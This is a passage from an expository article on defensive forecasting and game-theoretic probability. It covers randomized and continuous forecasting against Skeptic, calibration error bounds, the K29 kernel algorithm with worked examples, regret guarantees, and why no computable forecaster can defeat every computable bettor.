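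1. Skeptic announces the stake at every possible forecast, and this function may now jump.
2. Forecaster announces a set of possible forecasts and the probability of drawing each.
3. Reality chooses the outcome.
4. Random Number Generator draws the forecast, and Skeptic wins or loses accordingly.

Skeptic again buys 0.2 tickets when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells 0.2 otherwise, but Forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.50. If the event happens, Skeptic gains 0.102 at a forecast of 0.49 and loses 0.1 at 0.50. If it does not happen, Skeptic loses 0.098 at 0.49 and gains 0.1 at 0.50. In both cases the average gain is 0.001, a hundredth of the smallest gain Skeptic was previously guaranteed.

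The remaining 0.001 comes from the gap between the two prices, so Forecaster can shrink it by bringing them closer together. If Forecaster halves the gap every round, Skeptic's average gains over the whole game add up to no more than 0.002.

Vovk and Shafer used John von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that this works for any bounded betting function. If Forecaster knew the probability with which Reality would make the event happen, announcing it would hold Skeptic's average gain to zero. By the minimax theorem, Forecaster can do equally well without knowing it, by drawing a forecast at random from a suitable set of probabilities. The theorem requires a finite set of moves, so Forecaster uses a fine grid of forecasts, and Skeptic can still gain a tiny amount on average each round. Foster and Vohra's paper already included a version of this argument, which Vovk and Shafer credit to Sergiu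 Hart. Vovk and Shafer extended it from tests of calibration to every betting strategy.

Skeptic may still get lucky with the draws, so Vovk and Shafer let Forecaster bet against Random Number Generator, also starting with a capital of 1. Forecaster can make sure that Skeptic's capital never exceeds Forecaster's own by more than a chosen small percentage. Skeptic can then get rich only if Forecaster does too, which would be evidence that the random numbers are faulty. By Ville's inequality, if the random numbers are good, Forecaster has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so Skeptic has at most a 5 percent chance of getting much past 20. This guarantee is weaker than the one against continuous bettors, whose capital never rises.

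### Smearing the bets

Vovk showed in 2007 that the randomized method follows from the continuous one, although the minimax proof makes them look separate. He smears Skeptic's bets, replacing the bet at each forecast with a weighted average of the bets at a few forecasts around it. The weights change gradually with the forecast, so the smeared bets are continuous and some forecast is safe against them, up to an error as small as we like. Forecaster then draws one of the forecasts around that safe one, using the weights there as probabilities. On average, Skeptic's original bets gain what the smeared bets would have gained at the safe forecast.

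Suppose the smeared stake for the bettor who switches at 0.5 falls linearly from 0.2 at a forecast of 0.49 to −0.2 at 0.50. It is zero at the midpoint, 0.495, where the two forecasts have equal weights, so Forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, as before.

Vovk also found that Forecaster never has to randomize among more forecasts than there are possible outcomes, and that these forecasts can be as close together as Forecaster likes. If the possible outcomes are sun, cloud and rain, three nearly identical forecasts are enough. Forecaster therefore has to hide only the last few decimals of the forecast from Reality.

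But the hidden part has to keep getting smaller. V'yugin (2008) showed in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that a forecaster who always draws from a grid with fixed spacing can still lose. Reality can look at the announced probabilities and make the event fail if the forecast is more likely than not to be 0.5 or higher, and happen otherwise. Then, for forecasts on one side of 0.5, the total error divided by the number of rounds keeps returning to about a quarter of the spacing or more, which is 0.0025 for forecasts in whole percentages. An error of this size would matter little to most users, but a bettor can make as much money as they like from it, given enough rounds.

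Randomizing also requires keeping the drawn forecast secret until the outcome is chosen. If Reality sees it first, Dawid's construction works again. Foster and Hart point out that deterministic forecasts, by contrast, remain continuously calibrated even if the forecaster publishes them first and everyone reacts. The need for secrecy does not matter for rain, which does not respond to forecasts, but it is a serious obstacle for events such as a bank run, which the announcement itself could set off. The two methods also require different amounts of computation, because the randomized one solves a minimax problem each round and the deterministic one looks for a fixed point.

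*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) explores another way to avoid the secrecy, by letting the forecaster announce an interval instead of a single probability.

### Rounding a smooth forecast

A forecaster who has a continuous method can add the randomness at the end. Perdomo and Recht describe a simplified version of a procedure from Kakade and Foster. The forecaster computes a smooth defensive forecast, then randomly rounds it to one of the two nearest points on a grid, with probabilities chosen so that the rounded forecast equals the original on average.

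For example, suppose the forecast is 0.89 and the grid points are 0.05 apart. The forecaster has to announce either 0.85 or 0.90. If q is the probability of announcing 0.90, the average announcement is

0.90q + 0.85(1 − q) = 0.85 + 0.05q.

Setting this equal to 0.89 gives q = 0.8, so the forecaster announces 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. (Perdomo and Recht print these two probabilities swapped, which would make the average 0.86.) In general, the probability of rounding up is the distance from the lower grid point divided by the spacing.

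This rounding turns a sharp test into a continuous one. A sharp test might check only the days on which the forecaster announces exactly 0.90. A smooth forecast of 0.90 always leads to that announcement, one of 0.89 does so with probability 0.8, one of 0.87 with probability 0.4, and one of 0.85 never. On average, the test is therefore the same as checking the smooth forecasts near 0.90, each weighted by its probability of being rounded to 0.90. These weights change gradually with the smooth forecast, so the defensive forecaster can pass the test. Reality may know that the smooth forecast is 0.89, but must choose the outcome before learning which way it was rounded.

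### How small the calibration error can be

For each forecast value used, the standard measure of calibration error compares the number of events with the number expected. Suppose it rains on 34 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30 percent, and on 28 of the 50 days with a forecast of 60 percent. The forecasts implied 30 rainy days in each group, so the errors are 4 and 2, and the total is 6.

Without randomizing, a forecaster facing Dawid's Reality has a total error of at least T/2 after T rounds. Reality gives the same outcome every time a forecast value is repeated, so the errors at that value, each at least 0.5, never cancel. With randomizing, the classical methods achieve an expected total error of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds.

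Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains this rate as a compromise over how fine the grid should be. With m grid points, each gets about T/m forecasts on average, and chance produces an error of about √(T/m) at each point, or √(mT) in total. Restricting forecasts to the grid adds an error of up to about T/m. Over a million rounds, a grid of 10 points gives an error of about 3,000 from chance and up to 100,000 from restricting forecasts to the grid, while 1,000 points give about 32,000 and 1,000. The two errors are equal at 100 points, or T^(1/3), where each is 10,000.

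Nobody improved on the exponent of 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues lowered it by a small unspecified amount in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). Their forecaster offsets old errors with deliberate new ones. Suppose past forecasts of 0.7 have been too low, and today's chance of the event is 0.4. Forecasting 0.7 today is too high, which cancels part of the old error.

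Dagan and colleagues analysed such repairs with a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other fills it with a plus, which stands for forecasts that have been too low, or a minus, which stands for forecasts that have been too high. Before placing the sign, the second player may erase any minuses to the left of the cell and any pluses to the right, because a new forecast can repair those errors. The first player wants as many signs as possible to survive, and the second wants as few as possible. Dagan and colleagues proved that a good enough strategy for the second player gives a forecaster with an error below T^(2/3), and then found such a strategy.

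Their proof used the minimax theorem to remove the assumption that the forecaster knows today's true chance, so it showed that the forecaster exists without giving an efficient way to compute the forecasts. Zhang replaced that step with an explicit correction, which gave a forecaster whose total running time grows roughly as T^3.5. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a simpler strategy for the game and gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500.

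A fair coin forces any forecaster into an error of about √T. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T^0.54389, or about 1,800 over a million rounds before constant factors. This bound holds even if Reality fixes all the outcomes in advance. The true exponent therefore lies between 0.54389 and 0.66294.

Continuous tests are provably easier to satisfy. Ji and Gu proved that the best possible rate for smooth calibration error is √T, which for large T is lower than anything a forecaster can achieve on the sharp measure. Forecasters can reach this rate without randomizing. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method from 2025 whose forecasts could be made perfectly calibrated by changes totalling at most 2√T + 1. Over a million rounds, that averages at most about 0.002 per forecast.

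## From betting strategies to forecasting algorithms

The theorem turns any continuous betting strategy into a forecaster, but some strategies lead to useless forecasts. Vovk and colleagues began with the simplest strategy for the law of large numbers, which always buys, so Forecaster has to announce 1 every time. They then split Skeptic's capital into two accounts, one that always buys and one that always sells. As the stakes shrink towards zero, Forecaster's defence reduces to announcing 1 if more events have happened than the forecasts implied, and 0 if fewer have. Perdomo and Recht point out that a forecaster who starts at 0 and announces 0 in a tie repeats the previous outcome.

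The total error of these forecasts never exceeds 1, but they are not very informative. To get informative forecasts, Vovk and colleagues needed a more demanding Skeptic, who checks calibration near every possible forecast. They derived the K29 algorithm by defending against this Skeptic.

### Deriving K29

A single bettor can check the forecasts near 0.7 by buying tickets only when the forecast p is close to that value. The stake is εw(p) times the bettor's capital, where ε is a fixed fraction no larger than 0.5 and the window w is a continuous function that equals 1 at 0.7 and falls to 0 a short distance away. The bettor makes money if the events it bets on happen clearly more often than forecast.

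Each round multiplies the bettor's capital by 1 + εw(p)(y − p). Vovk and colleagues took logarithms of these factors and used the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t², which holds when t is between −0.5 and 0.5. They found that if the capital never exceeds C times its starting value, the average error (outcome minus forecast) near 0.7 is at most

ln C / (εW) + ε,

where W is the sum of the window's values at all the forecasts so far, or roughly the number of forecasts near 0.7.

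This bettor makes money only when forecasts are too low. A partner who sells instead of buying makes money when they are too high, and similar pairs can bet on forecasts near other values. Suppose Skeptic divides the capital equally among 200 such bettors, two for each of 100 windows. If Forecaster keeps the total from rising, no bettor's share can grow more than 200-fold, because none of the others can go below zero. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 forecasts near 0.7, the average error of those forecasts is at most 5.3/100 + 0.1, or about 0.15. With more forecasts, the bound falls towards 0.1, and with enough of them, a smaller ε would make it lower.

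Skeptic's total stake at a forecast p is the sum of all these bets. Vovk and colleagues noticed in trials that the size of ε made little difference as long as it was not too large, so they let it shrink towards zero. Let A be the total past error seen through one window, meaning the sum of w(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over the past rounds i. For very small ε, the buyer at that window has a capital of about 1 + εA and the seller about 1 − εA, if both started with 1. Their combined stake is

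εw(p)(1 + εA) − εw(p)(1 − εA) = 2ε²w(p)A.

Forecaster only needs to know where the total stake is positive, negative or zero, so the factor 2ε² makes no difference. Adding up the windows and collecting the terms for each past round gives

S(p) = Σ k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), where k(p, pᵢ) = Σ w(p)w(pᵢ).

The first sum runs over past rounds and the second over windows. The function k is a kernel, a measure of similarity. It is large if the same windows cover both forecasts and zero if no window covers both.

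Vovk and colleagues used densely packed bell-shaped windows with a standard deviation of σ. Apart from a constant factor, and ignoring small effects at the ends of the range, these give the Gaussian kernel

k(p, p′) = exp(−(p − p′)²/4σ²).

If σ is 0.01, an error made at a forecast 0.01 away counts for 78 percent of its size, one made 0.02 away counts for 37 percent, and one made 0.05 away counts for only 0.2 percent. The defensive forecaster that faced Dawid's Reality earlier also used K29, with a simpler kernel.

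The windows can also depend on the object x, such as the day's barometer reading. The kernel then measures the similarity between (p, x) and (pᵢ, xᵢ), so a past error has a large weight only if both its forecast and its object were similar to the current ones. Where possible, K29 outputs a forecast at which the weighted past errors sum to zero.

### Three rounds by hand

Each round of K29 runs as follows:

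1. Read the object x.
2. Form the function S(p) by adding up all past errors, each weighted by the similarity between its round and the situation (p, x).
3. Announce a forecast at which S is zero. If S is positive everywhere, announce 1, and if it is negative everywhere, announce 0.
4. Read the outcome and record the new error.

Suppose the event is rain and x indicates whether the morning is windy or calm. A simple kernel is 1 − |p − p′| if both mornings are windy or both are calm, and half of that otherwise.

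| Day | Morning | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | windy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | calm | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | windy | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

On day 1 there are no past errors, so S is zero everywhere and any forecast is safe. Forecaster picks 0.5, and it rains.

On day 2 the only past error is 0.5, from a morning with different wind, so S(p) = 0.25(1 − |p − 0.5|). This is positive for every p, so Forecaster has to announce 1, but the day stays dry.

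On day 3 the windy day's error has full weight and the calm day's has half, so

S(p) = 0.5(1 − |p − 0.5|) − 0.5p.

This is zero at p = 0.75. If the third morning had been calm, the weights would have been reversed and the forecast about 0.17. After one rainy windy day and one dry calm day, the algorithm already gives rain a much higher chance when it is windy than when it is calm.

A computer can find the zero by repeatedly halving the range. It evaluates S at the midpoint, keeps the upper half if S is positive there and the lower half otherwise, and repeats. Ten halvings, the number Vovk and colleagues used, locate the forecast to within about 0.0005. If S has the same sign everywhere, the search converges to the correct end of the range. Perdomo and Recht note that approximate zeros suffice for the guarantees below if the approximation improves fast enough from round to round.

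### The square-root guarantee

The choice of kernel determines which faults the forecasts will avoid. Every kernel corresponds to a way of describing a situation (p, x) by a possibly infinite list of numbers called features. The kernel's value for two situations is the inner product of their lists, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, the kernel 1 + pp′ comes from the features 1 and p.

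A function h belongs to the kernel's space if it is a weighted sum of the features. Its norm ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If several sets of weights give the same function, the norm is the smallest of the resulting values. The space of the kernel 1 + pp′ consists of all straight lines a + bp, each with norm √(a² + b²).

Suppose the kernel of a situation with itself never exceeds M². K29 then guarantees, for every h in the space and every number of rounds T, that

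|Σ h(pₜ, xₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)| ≤ ‖h‖ M √T.

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes. With the kernel 1 + pp′, M² is 2. For h = 1, the total error after 10,000 rounds is at most about 141, so the average forecast is within about 0.014 of the frequency of the event.

The proof expands a square. Multiply the feature list of each past round by that round's error, and add the results to get a single list V. When a new round adds its error e times its feature list Φ, the squared length of V becomes

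|V + eΦ|² = |V|² + 2e⟨V, Φ⟩ + e²|Φ|²,

where ⟨V, Φ⟩ is the inner product. This inner product is exactly the stake S at the announced forecast, so the middle term is twice what Skeptic gains in the round. A defensive forecast never lets it be positive. The last term is at most M², because no error is larger than 1. After T rounds, the squared length of V is therefore at most M²T.

The sum in the guarantee is the inner product of V with the list of weights that defines h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product of the two lengths, which is at most ‖h‖ times M√T.

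In the example with windy and calm mornings, the last terms are 0.25, 1 and 0.0625. The middle terms are 0, −0.25 and 0, since Skeptic lost money only on day 2. The squared length of V after three days is therefore 1.0625, well below the limit of 3.

K29 is named after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the law of large numbers, which also expands a square. In that proof, the middle terms are zero on average because the probabilities are the true ones. K29 chooses forecasts that keep these terms from being positive, and it doesn't need true probabilities.

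### A version with half the error

Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, improved the guarantee by a factor of two. The modified algorithm, K29*, adds one term to Skeptic's stake: (0.5 − p) times the kernel of the current situation with itself. This pulls forecasts towards 0.5. In the example, K29* would announce 0.7 on day 2 instead of 1. (The names are not consistent across sources: *K 29*, a page on a Royal Holloway website, uses the shorter name for the modified algorithm.)

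The extra term works because of an identity that holds for both outcomes:

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The last part is a bet, so Skeptic can add it to the stake and Forecaster can defend against it. That leaves only p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the bound falls to ‖h‖M√T/2. Vovk also proved that no algorithm can improve on the exact bound, which has the sum of p(1 − p) times the kernel under the square root. Reality can always choose outcomes so that, after every round, some function in the space reaches this bound.

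True probabilities would not meet this guarantee. If every event has a 50 percent chance, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the total error of correct forecasts will eventually exceed any given multiple of √T. Vovk had little doubt that true probabilities are more useful than any that an algorithm can produce, but he found it unclear in what other way they are better. He called this the "puzzle of the iterated logarithm".

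### What the guarantee implies for calibration

If h is a window around one forecast value, the guarantee limits the calibration error near that value. Vovk worked this out for a window that rises in a straight line to 1, stays there and then falls again. Suppose h is 1 for forecasts between 0.67 and 0.73, and 0 for those below 0.63 or above 0.77. After a million rounds, the total error of K29* in this window is at most about 4,080. If 100,000 of the forecasts fell there, their average error is at most 0.041. If only 1,000 did, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest average error possible. In general, the bound is useful only when the number of forecasts near a value is much larger than √T.

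If h is instead a window around one kind of object, the guarantee limits the average error on rounds with similar objects. Vovk calls this property resolution. The forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning, whatever the barometer shows, is calibrated but has poor resolution.

Forecasts can have both calibration and resolution and still be systematically wrong. Suppose half of all days are windy, and on both windy and calm days the forecaster says 40 percent half the time and 60 percent the other half. On windy days it rains half the time after either forecast. On calm days it rains 30 percent of the time after a forecast of 40 percent and 70 percent of the time after a forecast of 60 percent. The forecasts are right on average for each forecast value and for each kind of day, but they are off by 10 points in every combination of the two. K29 corrects such errors as well if its kernel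 compares forecasts and objects jointly.

Smooth calibration considers many test functions at once. It takes the largest total error, Σ h(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ), over all functions h that have values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. To bound it, Vovk used a kernel whose space contains all of these functions:

k(p, p′) = ½ min(p, p′)² + ½ min(1 − p, 1 − p′)² + 5/6.

In this space, the squared norm of a function is the square of its average value plus the average of its squared slope. Both are at most 1 for the functions in question, so no norm exceeds √2. The kernel of a forecast with itself is ½p² + ½(1 − p)² + 5/6, which is largest at p = 0 and p = 1, where it equals 4/3. The smooth calibration error of K29 is therefore at most

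√2 × √(4/3) × √T = √(8T/3), or about 1.63√T.

Perdomo and Recht give √(2T), which leaves out the factor from the kernel. With that factor included, the bound after a million rounds is about 1,630, or 0.0016 per forecast, and K29* halves it. Ji and Gu's lower bound means that only the constant can be improved.

The Gaussian kernel has a similar effect on a wider class of functions. Vovk showed that, for barometer readings or other objects that range over a bounded closed interval, it makes the average error tend to zero for every continuous test function. This holds however wide the bell is, which Vovk found somewhat counterintuitive. With a wide bell, the guarantee still covers sharp windows, but it takes longer to become useful for them because they have large norms in the kernel's space.

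### Acting on the forecasts

Many people consult a forecast to make a decision. Suppose an action a leads to a loss ℓ(a, y) when the outcome is y. Given a forecast p, a decision maker can treat p as the true probability and pick the action π(p) with the smallest expected loss. The decision maker's regret is the total loss from these choices minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

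For any action, the difference between the actual loss and the loss expected at a forecast p is

(y − p)(ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)).

This has the same form as the terms in K29's guarantee. Perdomo and Recht therefore run K29 with two features. One is ℓ(π(p), 1) − ℓ(π(p), 0), which shows how much the outcome matters to the decision maker at forecast p. The other is the constant B, the largest difference that the outcome can make to the loss from any action. Each feature is at most B in size, so M is at most B√2. The bound on regret then takes three steps:

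1. The decision maker's actual total loss exceeds the total expected loss by at most B√(2T), by K29's guarantee.
2. The expected loss is no higher than that of any fixed action, because π(p) minimizes it every round.
3. The fixed action's total expected loss exceeds its actual loss by at most B√(2T), again by K29's guarantee.

The regret is therefore at most 2B√(2T). For example, if the action is a prediction between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error, then π(p) = p and B = 1. After a million rounds, the total loss is at most about 2,830 higher than that of the best constant prediction, or 0.003 per round.

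The argument requires the first feature to be continuous in p. It is not continuous for the traveller described earlier, who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5. When the forecast is below 0.5, the traveller's loss is 1 greater if it rains than if it stays dry. At 0.5 and above, the loss is the same either way, so the feature jumps from 1 to 0. Reality could exploit the traveller's threshold because of this jump.

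*Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* (Vovk, 2005) uses the same three steps but handles such jumps by having Forecaster announce a second number q, also between 0 and 1, which breaks ties between equally good actions. For the traveller, q could be the probability of carrying the umbrella when the forecast is exactly 0.5. As q goes from 0 to 1, the effect of rain on the expected loss falls gradually from 1 to 0, which fills the gap. Vovk orders the pairs (p, q) first by p and then by q. A stake that is continuous in this order and takes both signs must be zero somewhere, so the defence works as before. The method requires actions between the two extremes, which the traveller can get by tossing a biased coin, provided Reality cannot see the result.

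Decision makers can also compete with rules that use the object x. Suppose x is a single number and a rule D(x) predicts the outcome from it. Vovk proved that some strategy has a total squared error at most

(3/8)(‖2D − 1‖ + 1)√T

above that of D, for all such rules at the same time. The norm here is the square root of ∫f² + ∫(f′)², taken over the whole line, so it is large for rules that change abruptly. For instance, the rule D(x) = ½ + ½exp(−|x|) predicts 1 at x = 0 and moves towards 0.5 on both sides. For this rule 2D − 1 has norm √2, and the extra loss after 10,000 rounds is at most about 91, or 0.009 per round. When the loss is the absolute error, the factor of 3/8 becomes √6/4, or about 0.61.

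Forecaster can pursue several of these aims together by adding their kernels. Perdomo and Recht combine the kernel for smooth calibration with one for competing against linear rules, which gives forecasts with both guarantees. However, adding kernels increases M. A second kernel with the same bound as the first multiplies both M and the error bound in every guarantee by √2.

A much stronger bound is possible if the competitors are a finite list of N experts. Perdomo and Recht give each expert a weight that grows exponentially with how far the expert has outperformed Forecaster, then look for a forecast that keeps the sum of the weights from rising. If the loss is the squared error, Forecaster's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most (ln N)/2. For 1,000 experts this is about 3.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

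For logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, each expert's weight in this method is the capital of a bettor who trusts that expert and bets against Forecaster. The safe forecast is the average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by capital. Forecaster's total loss then exceeds the best expert's by at most ln N. The experts may even revise their advice after seeing the forecast, as long as the revision depends continuously on it. Vovk calls such experts "second-guessing".

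Regret has a serious limitation if decisions influence outcomes. Vovk illustrates it with a decision maker who chooses between actions 0 and 1, while Reality always copies the choice. The losses are as follows:

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Action 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the decision maker believes that the outcome will always be 0. Action 0 is the best choice given that belief, and each round the outcome is 0 and the loss is 1. The forecasts are perfect and the regret is zero, because action 1 would have lost 2 against the outcomes that occurred. But if the decision maker had chosen action 1, the outcome would have been 1 and the loss 0. The regret bound still holds in such cases, but low regret is reassuring only for what Vovk calls a small decision maker, whose actions do not affect later events.

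### Experiments and later uses

In their original paper, Vovk and colleagues tested K29 on 1,000 simulated random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, using the Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.01. They compared it with Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the past frequency of ones. The two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable.

They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecast fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, it rose again but paused around 0.5, "as if expecting the process to reverse to the original probability". Laplace's rule adapts much more slowly because it gives every past bit equal weight. If about half of the random bits were ones, its forecast was still about 0.25 after the thousand zeros and had only returned to about 0.5 by the end. K29 probably reacted faster because its kernel gives almost no weight to errors made at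 forecasts far from the current one, so the long record near 0.5 had almost no effect once the forecast had moved away.

Vovk and colleagues obtained these results from one random sequence, without objects, and published them as graphs without scores. The simulation shows that K29 gives sensible forecasts for a steady process and can follow an abrupt change. It does not compare K29 with methods designed to detect changes, which would be a harder test than Laplace's rule.

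A second study, Vovk's *Experiments with the K29 algorithm* (October 2004), tested the algorithm on a popular benchmark data set. The Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group lists it as Working Paper 9. Vovk and colleagues cite it for the statement that K29 "performs well" on that data set, but they give no figures. Both studies were early checks that the method worked at all, and they don't show whether a user today should prefer it to other forecasting methods.

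The more recent uses described in Perdomo and Recht's 2025 tutorial are mathematical results, and the tutorial contains no experiments. It draws on *From fairness to infinity* (2025), in which Dwork, Hays and colleagues study prediction in evolving graphs (networks that change over time). The tutorial refers to that paper for the details of why approximate zeros are enough, and it simplifies the paper's method for forecasting quantiles, such as the level a river will stay below on 90 percent of days.

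Quantile forecasts are difficult for a defensive forecaster because the score jumps when the forecast passes the actual level. The forecaster again draws at random between two very close forecasts, here two at which S has opposite signs. The guaranteed bound still grows only as √T, and it can hold separately for chosen groups of days, such as those after heavy rain. But the outcomes must be somewhat random. Reality may change the distribution of river levels every day but may not concentrate the probability on a single level.

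Perdomo and Recht also adapt defensive forecasting to a fixed data set, the usual situation in machine learning. The algorithm goes through the n examples once, as if they were arriving one at a time, and saves the forecasting rule it uses at each step. To forecast a new case, it picks one of the saved rules at random. If the examples and the new case are independent draws from the same source, the expected error is at most the guarantee for n rounds divided by n. A total error of order √n becomes an average error of order 1/√n. This result relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which K29 itself does not need.

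## From one bettor to all computable bettors

K29 already faces many bettors at once, because its Skeptic divides its capital among bettors who each watch a different range of forecasts. Forecaster can handle any list of continuous strategies in the same way. The method works only if Forecaster can produce the list, but no program can list every computable strategy.

### Splitting one capital

Skeptic gives strategy k a positive share wₖ of the starting capital of 1, and the shares add up to at most 1. Each strategy bets only with the money in its own account, which holds wₖKₖ if the strategy would turn a capital of 1 into Kₖ. Skeptic's capital is the sum of the accounts, and Skeptic's stake at a forecast p is the sum of the strategies' stakes at p. In his work on prequential probability, Vovk also uses the fact that adding up the capitals of bettors who never go into debt gives the capital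 of another such bettor.

If Forecaster defends against the combined stake, the sum of the accounts never rises above 1. Since no account is negative, none can hold more than the sum. So wₖKₖ ≤ 1, which means that

Kₖ ≤ 1/wₖ.

With 1,000 strategies and equal shares, no strategy can multiply its money more than a thousandfold, however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, that limits its average growth to 0.07 percent per round.

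For example, suppose there are two bettors with equal shares. One thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and stakes its capital times 0.8 − p. The other thinks it is 0.4 and stakes its capital times 0.4 − p. Their combined stake is

0.5(0.8 − p) + 0.5(0.4 − p) = 0.6 − p,

so Forecaster announces 0.6. The first bettor buys 0.1 tickets and the second sells 0.1. If it rains, the first account grows to 0.54 and the second falls to 0.46. The next combined stake is 0.616 − p, so the forecast moves towards the bettor who did better. An individual bettor can now make money, which was impossible when Forecaster defended against one strategy alone, but only from the losses of the others.

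A thousandfold gain is normally strong evidence against the forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence if someone picked the richest of 1,000 bettors. Even if the forecasts were the true probabilities, each bettor could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a gain, so one of them might well make it by luck. The combined capital corrects for this selection, and it has not grown.

The list can also be infinite. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the bound for the 20th strategy is about a million. Giving the kth strategy a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) lowers this bound to 420, and the shares still add up to 1. Strategies far down the list always have weak bounds, so Forecaster should put the most worrying ones near the top.

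### What the mixture requires

Debt did not matter when Forecaster defended against a single strategy, but in a mixture one strategy's debt could hide another's gains. For example, accounts of 1,000 and −999 add up to only 1, so a bound on the total would not limit what each strategy can win. Forecaster can prevent debt by capping every strategy at one ticket bought or sold per unit of capital, because nobody can lose more than 1 on a ticket. Continuous stakes remain continuous under this cap.

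The combined stake must also be continuous. Vovk and colleagues note that a finite mixture of continuous strategies always meets this condition, but infinite mixtures need more care. The cap prevents any strategy from more than doubling its capital in a round. V'yugin uses such a doubling bound to show that an infinite mixture with shares of 1/2ᵏ has a finite stake. The same bound shows that strategies far down the list have little effect. By the start of round 10, no strategy can have multiplied its capital by more than 512, so all the strategies after the 30th together stake at most 512/2³⁰, or about 0.0000005 tickets. A finite sum of continuous functions can therefore approximate the combined stake as closely as we like, so the combined stake is continuous.

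Takemura's lemma works even without the cap. It requires only lower semicontinuity, and a sum of nonnegative lower semicontinuous functions is always lower semicontinuous.

Finally, Forecaster needs a list of strategies that a program can work through, and each strategy must produce its stake in finite time. No program can run infinitely many strategies in one round, so strategy k joins in round k. The cap lets its capital at most double each round, so it misses at most k − 1 doublings, and its capital counted from the first round is at most 2ᵏ⁻¹/wₖ. This bound is much larger than before but still fixed for each strategy.

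### A bettor who runs the forecaster's program

Now suppose the forecaster is a finished computer program whose forecasts are rational numbers, meaning fractions such as 47/100. A bettor can defeat it as follows:

1. Run the forecaster's program on the history and today's object to find the forecast q that it is about to announce.
2. If q is below 0.5, offer to buy half a ticket per unit of capital at any price.
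3. Otherwise, offer to sell half a ticket per unit of capital at any price.

Reality runs the same program and makes the event happen exactly when q is below 0.5. When the bettor buys, the gain per unit of capital is (1 − q)/2, which is more than 0.25. When the bettor sells, it is q/2, which is at least 0.25. The bettor's capital therefore grows by at least 25% every round, and more than 86-fold in 20 rounds.

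K29 is such a program. In the earlier example with Dawid's Reality, its calibration Skeptic gained nothing in six rounds. Against the same forecasts and outcomes, the new bettor almost quadruples its money:

| Round | Forecast | Bet | Outcome | Bettor's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | sell | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.470 | buy | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.485 | buy | 1 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 0.495 | buy | 1 | 2.49 |
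| 5 | 0.511 | sell | 0 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 0.498 | buy | 1 | 3.91 |

The bettor in Dawid's example had a stake that jumped when the announced forecast reached 0.5. This bettor's stake does not depend on the announced forecast, so it is continuous, and requiring continuity does not help. A forecaster who saw the stake first could stay safe by announcing 1 or 0, but the program was complete before the bettor chose a strategy.

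If the forecaster includes this bettor in its mixture, it has to run the bettor's program to find the stake. That program runs the forecaster's program, which runs the bettor's program again, and so on without end, so neither program ever produces a number.

The forecasts are assumed to be rational only so that the bettor can compare them with 0.5 exactly. If they are real numbers, the bettor can compute each one to within 0.01 and compare the approximation with 0.5. As long as Reality uses the same approximation, the bettor's capital still grows by a factor of at least 1.245 every round.

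The bettor can also exploit a forecaster that randomizes. It can go through every possible result of the program's coin tosses, compute the average forecast, and buy if that average is below 0.5. If Reality follows the same rule, the average gain is again at least a quarter of the capital, and no draw can produce a loss. Random forecasts worked against Dawid's bettor because its stake depended on decimals that Reality could not see, but the new bettor doesn't need them.

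### The order of the quantifiers

These results are compatible because they make different claims:

- For every computable continuous strategy, there is a computable forecaster that keeps it from gaining.
- There is one computable forecaster that keeps the capital of every computable continuous strategy within some bound.

The first claim is true, and Vovk states it for a wide class of forecasting games. The second is false because, for any given forecaster, some bettor can run its program. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

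By mixing the strategies on any computable list, we can build one computable forecaster that limits the winnings of them all, apart from rounding errors that can be made as small as we like. This forecaster does not limit a bettor who runs its program, so that bettor cannot be on the list. We can add that bettor and build a new mixture, but another bettor can then run the new program.

It follows that no program can list all the computable strategies that always give an answer. If one could, the mixture of those strategies would give a computable forecaster that limits every computable bettor. This is impossible, because for every computable forecaster there is a computable bettor who defeats it.

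One master program can list all programs and run any of them, a basic theorem of computability that Hu and Shmaya (2013) use in *Expressible inspections*. But the list includes programs that run forever on some inputs. Removing them would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, and Turing proved that no program can do this. A forecaster who waits for every program on the list to answer may never announce a forecast, and one who gives up after a fixed time may ignore a strategy that is slow but always answers.

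### Bettors with a time limit

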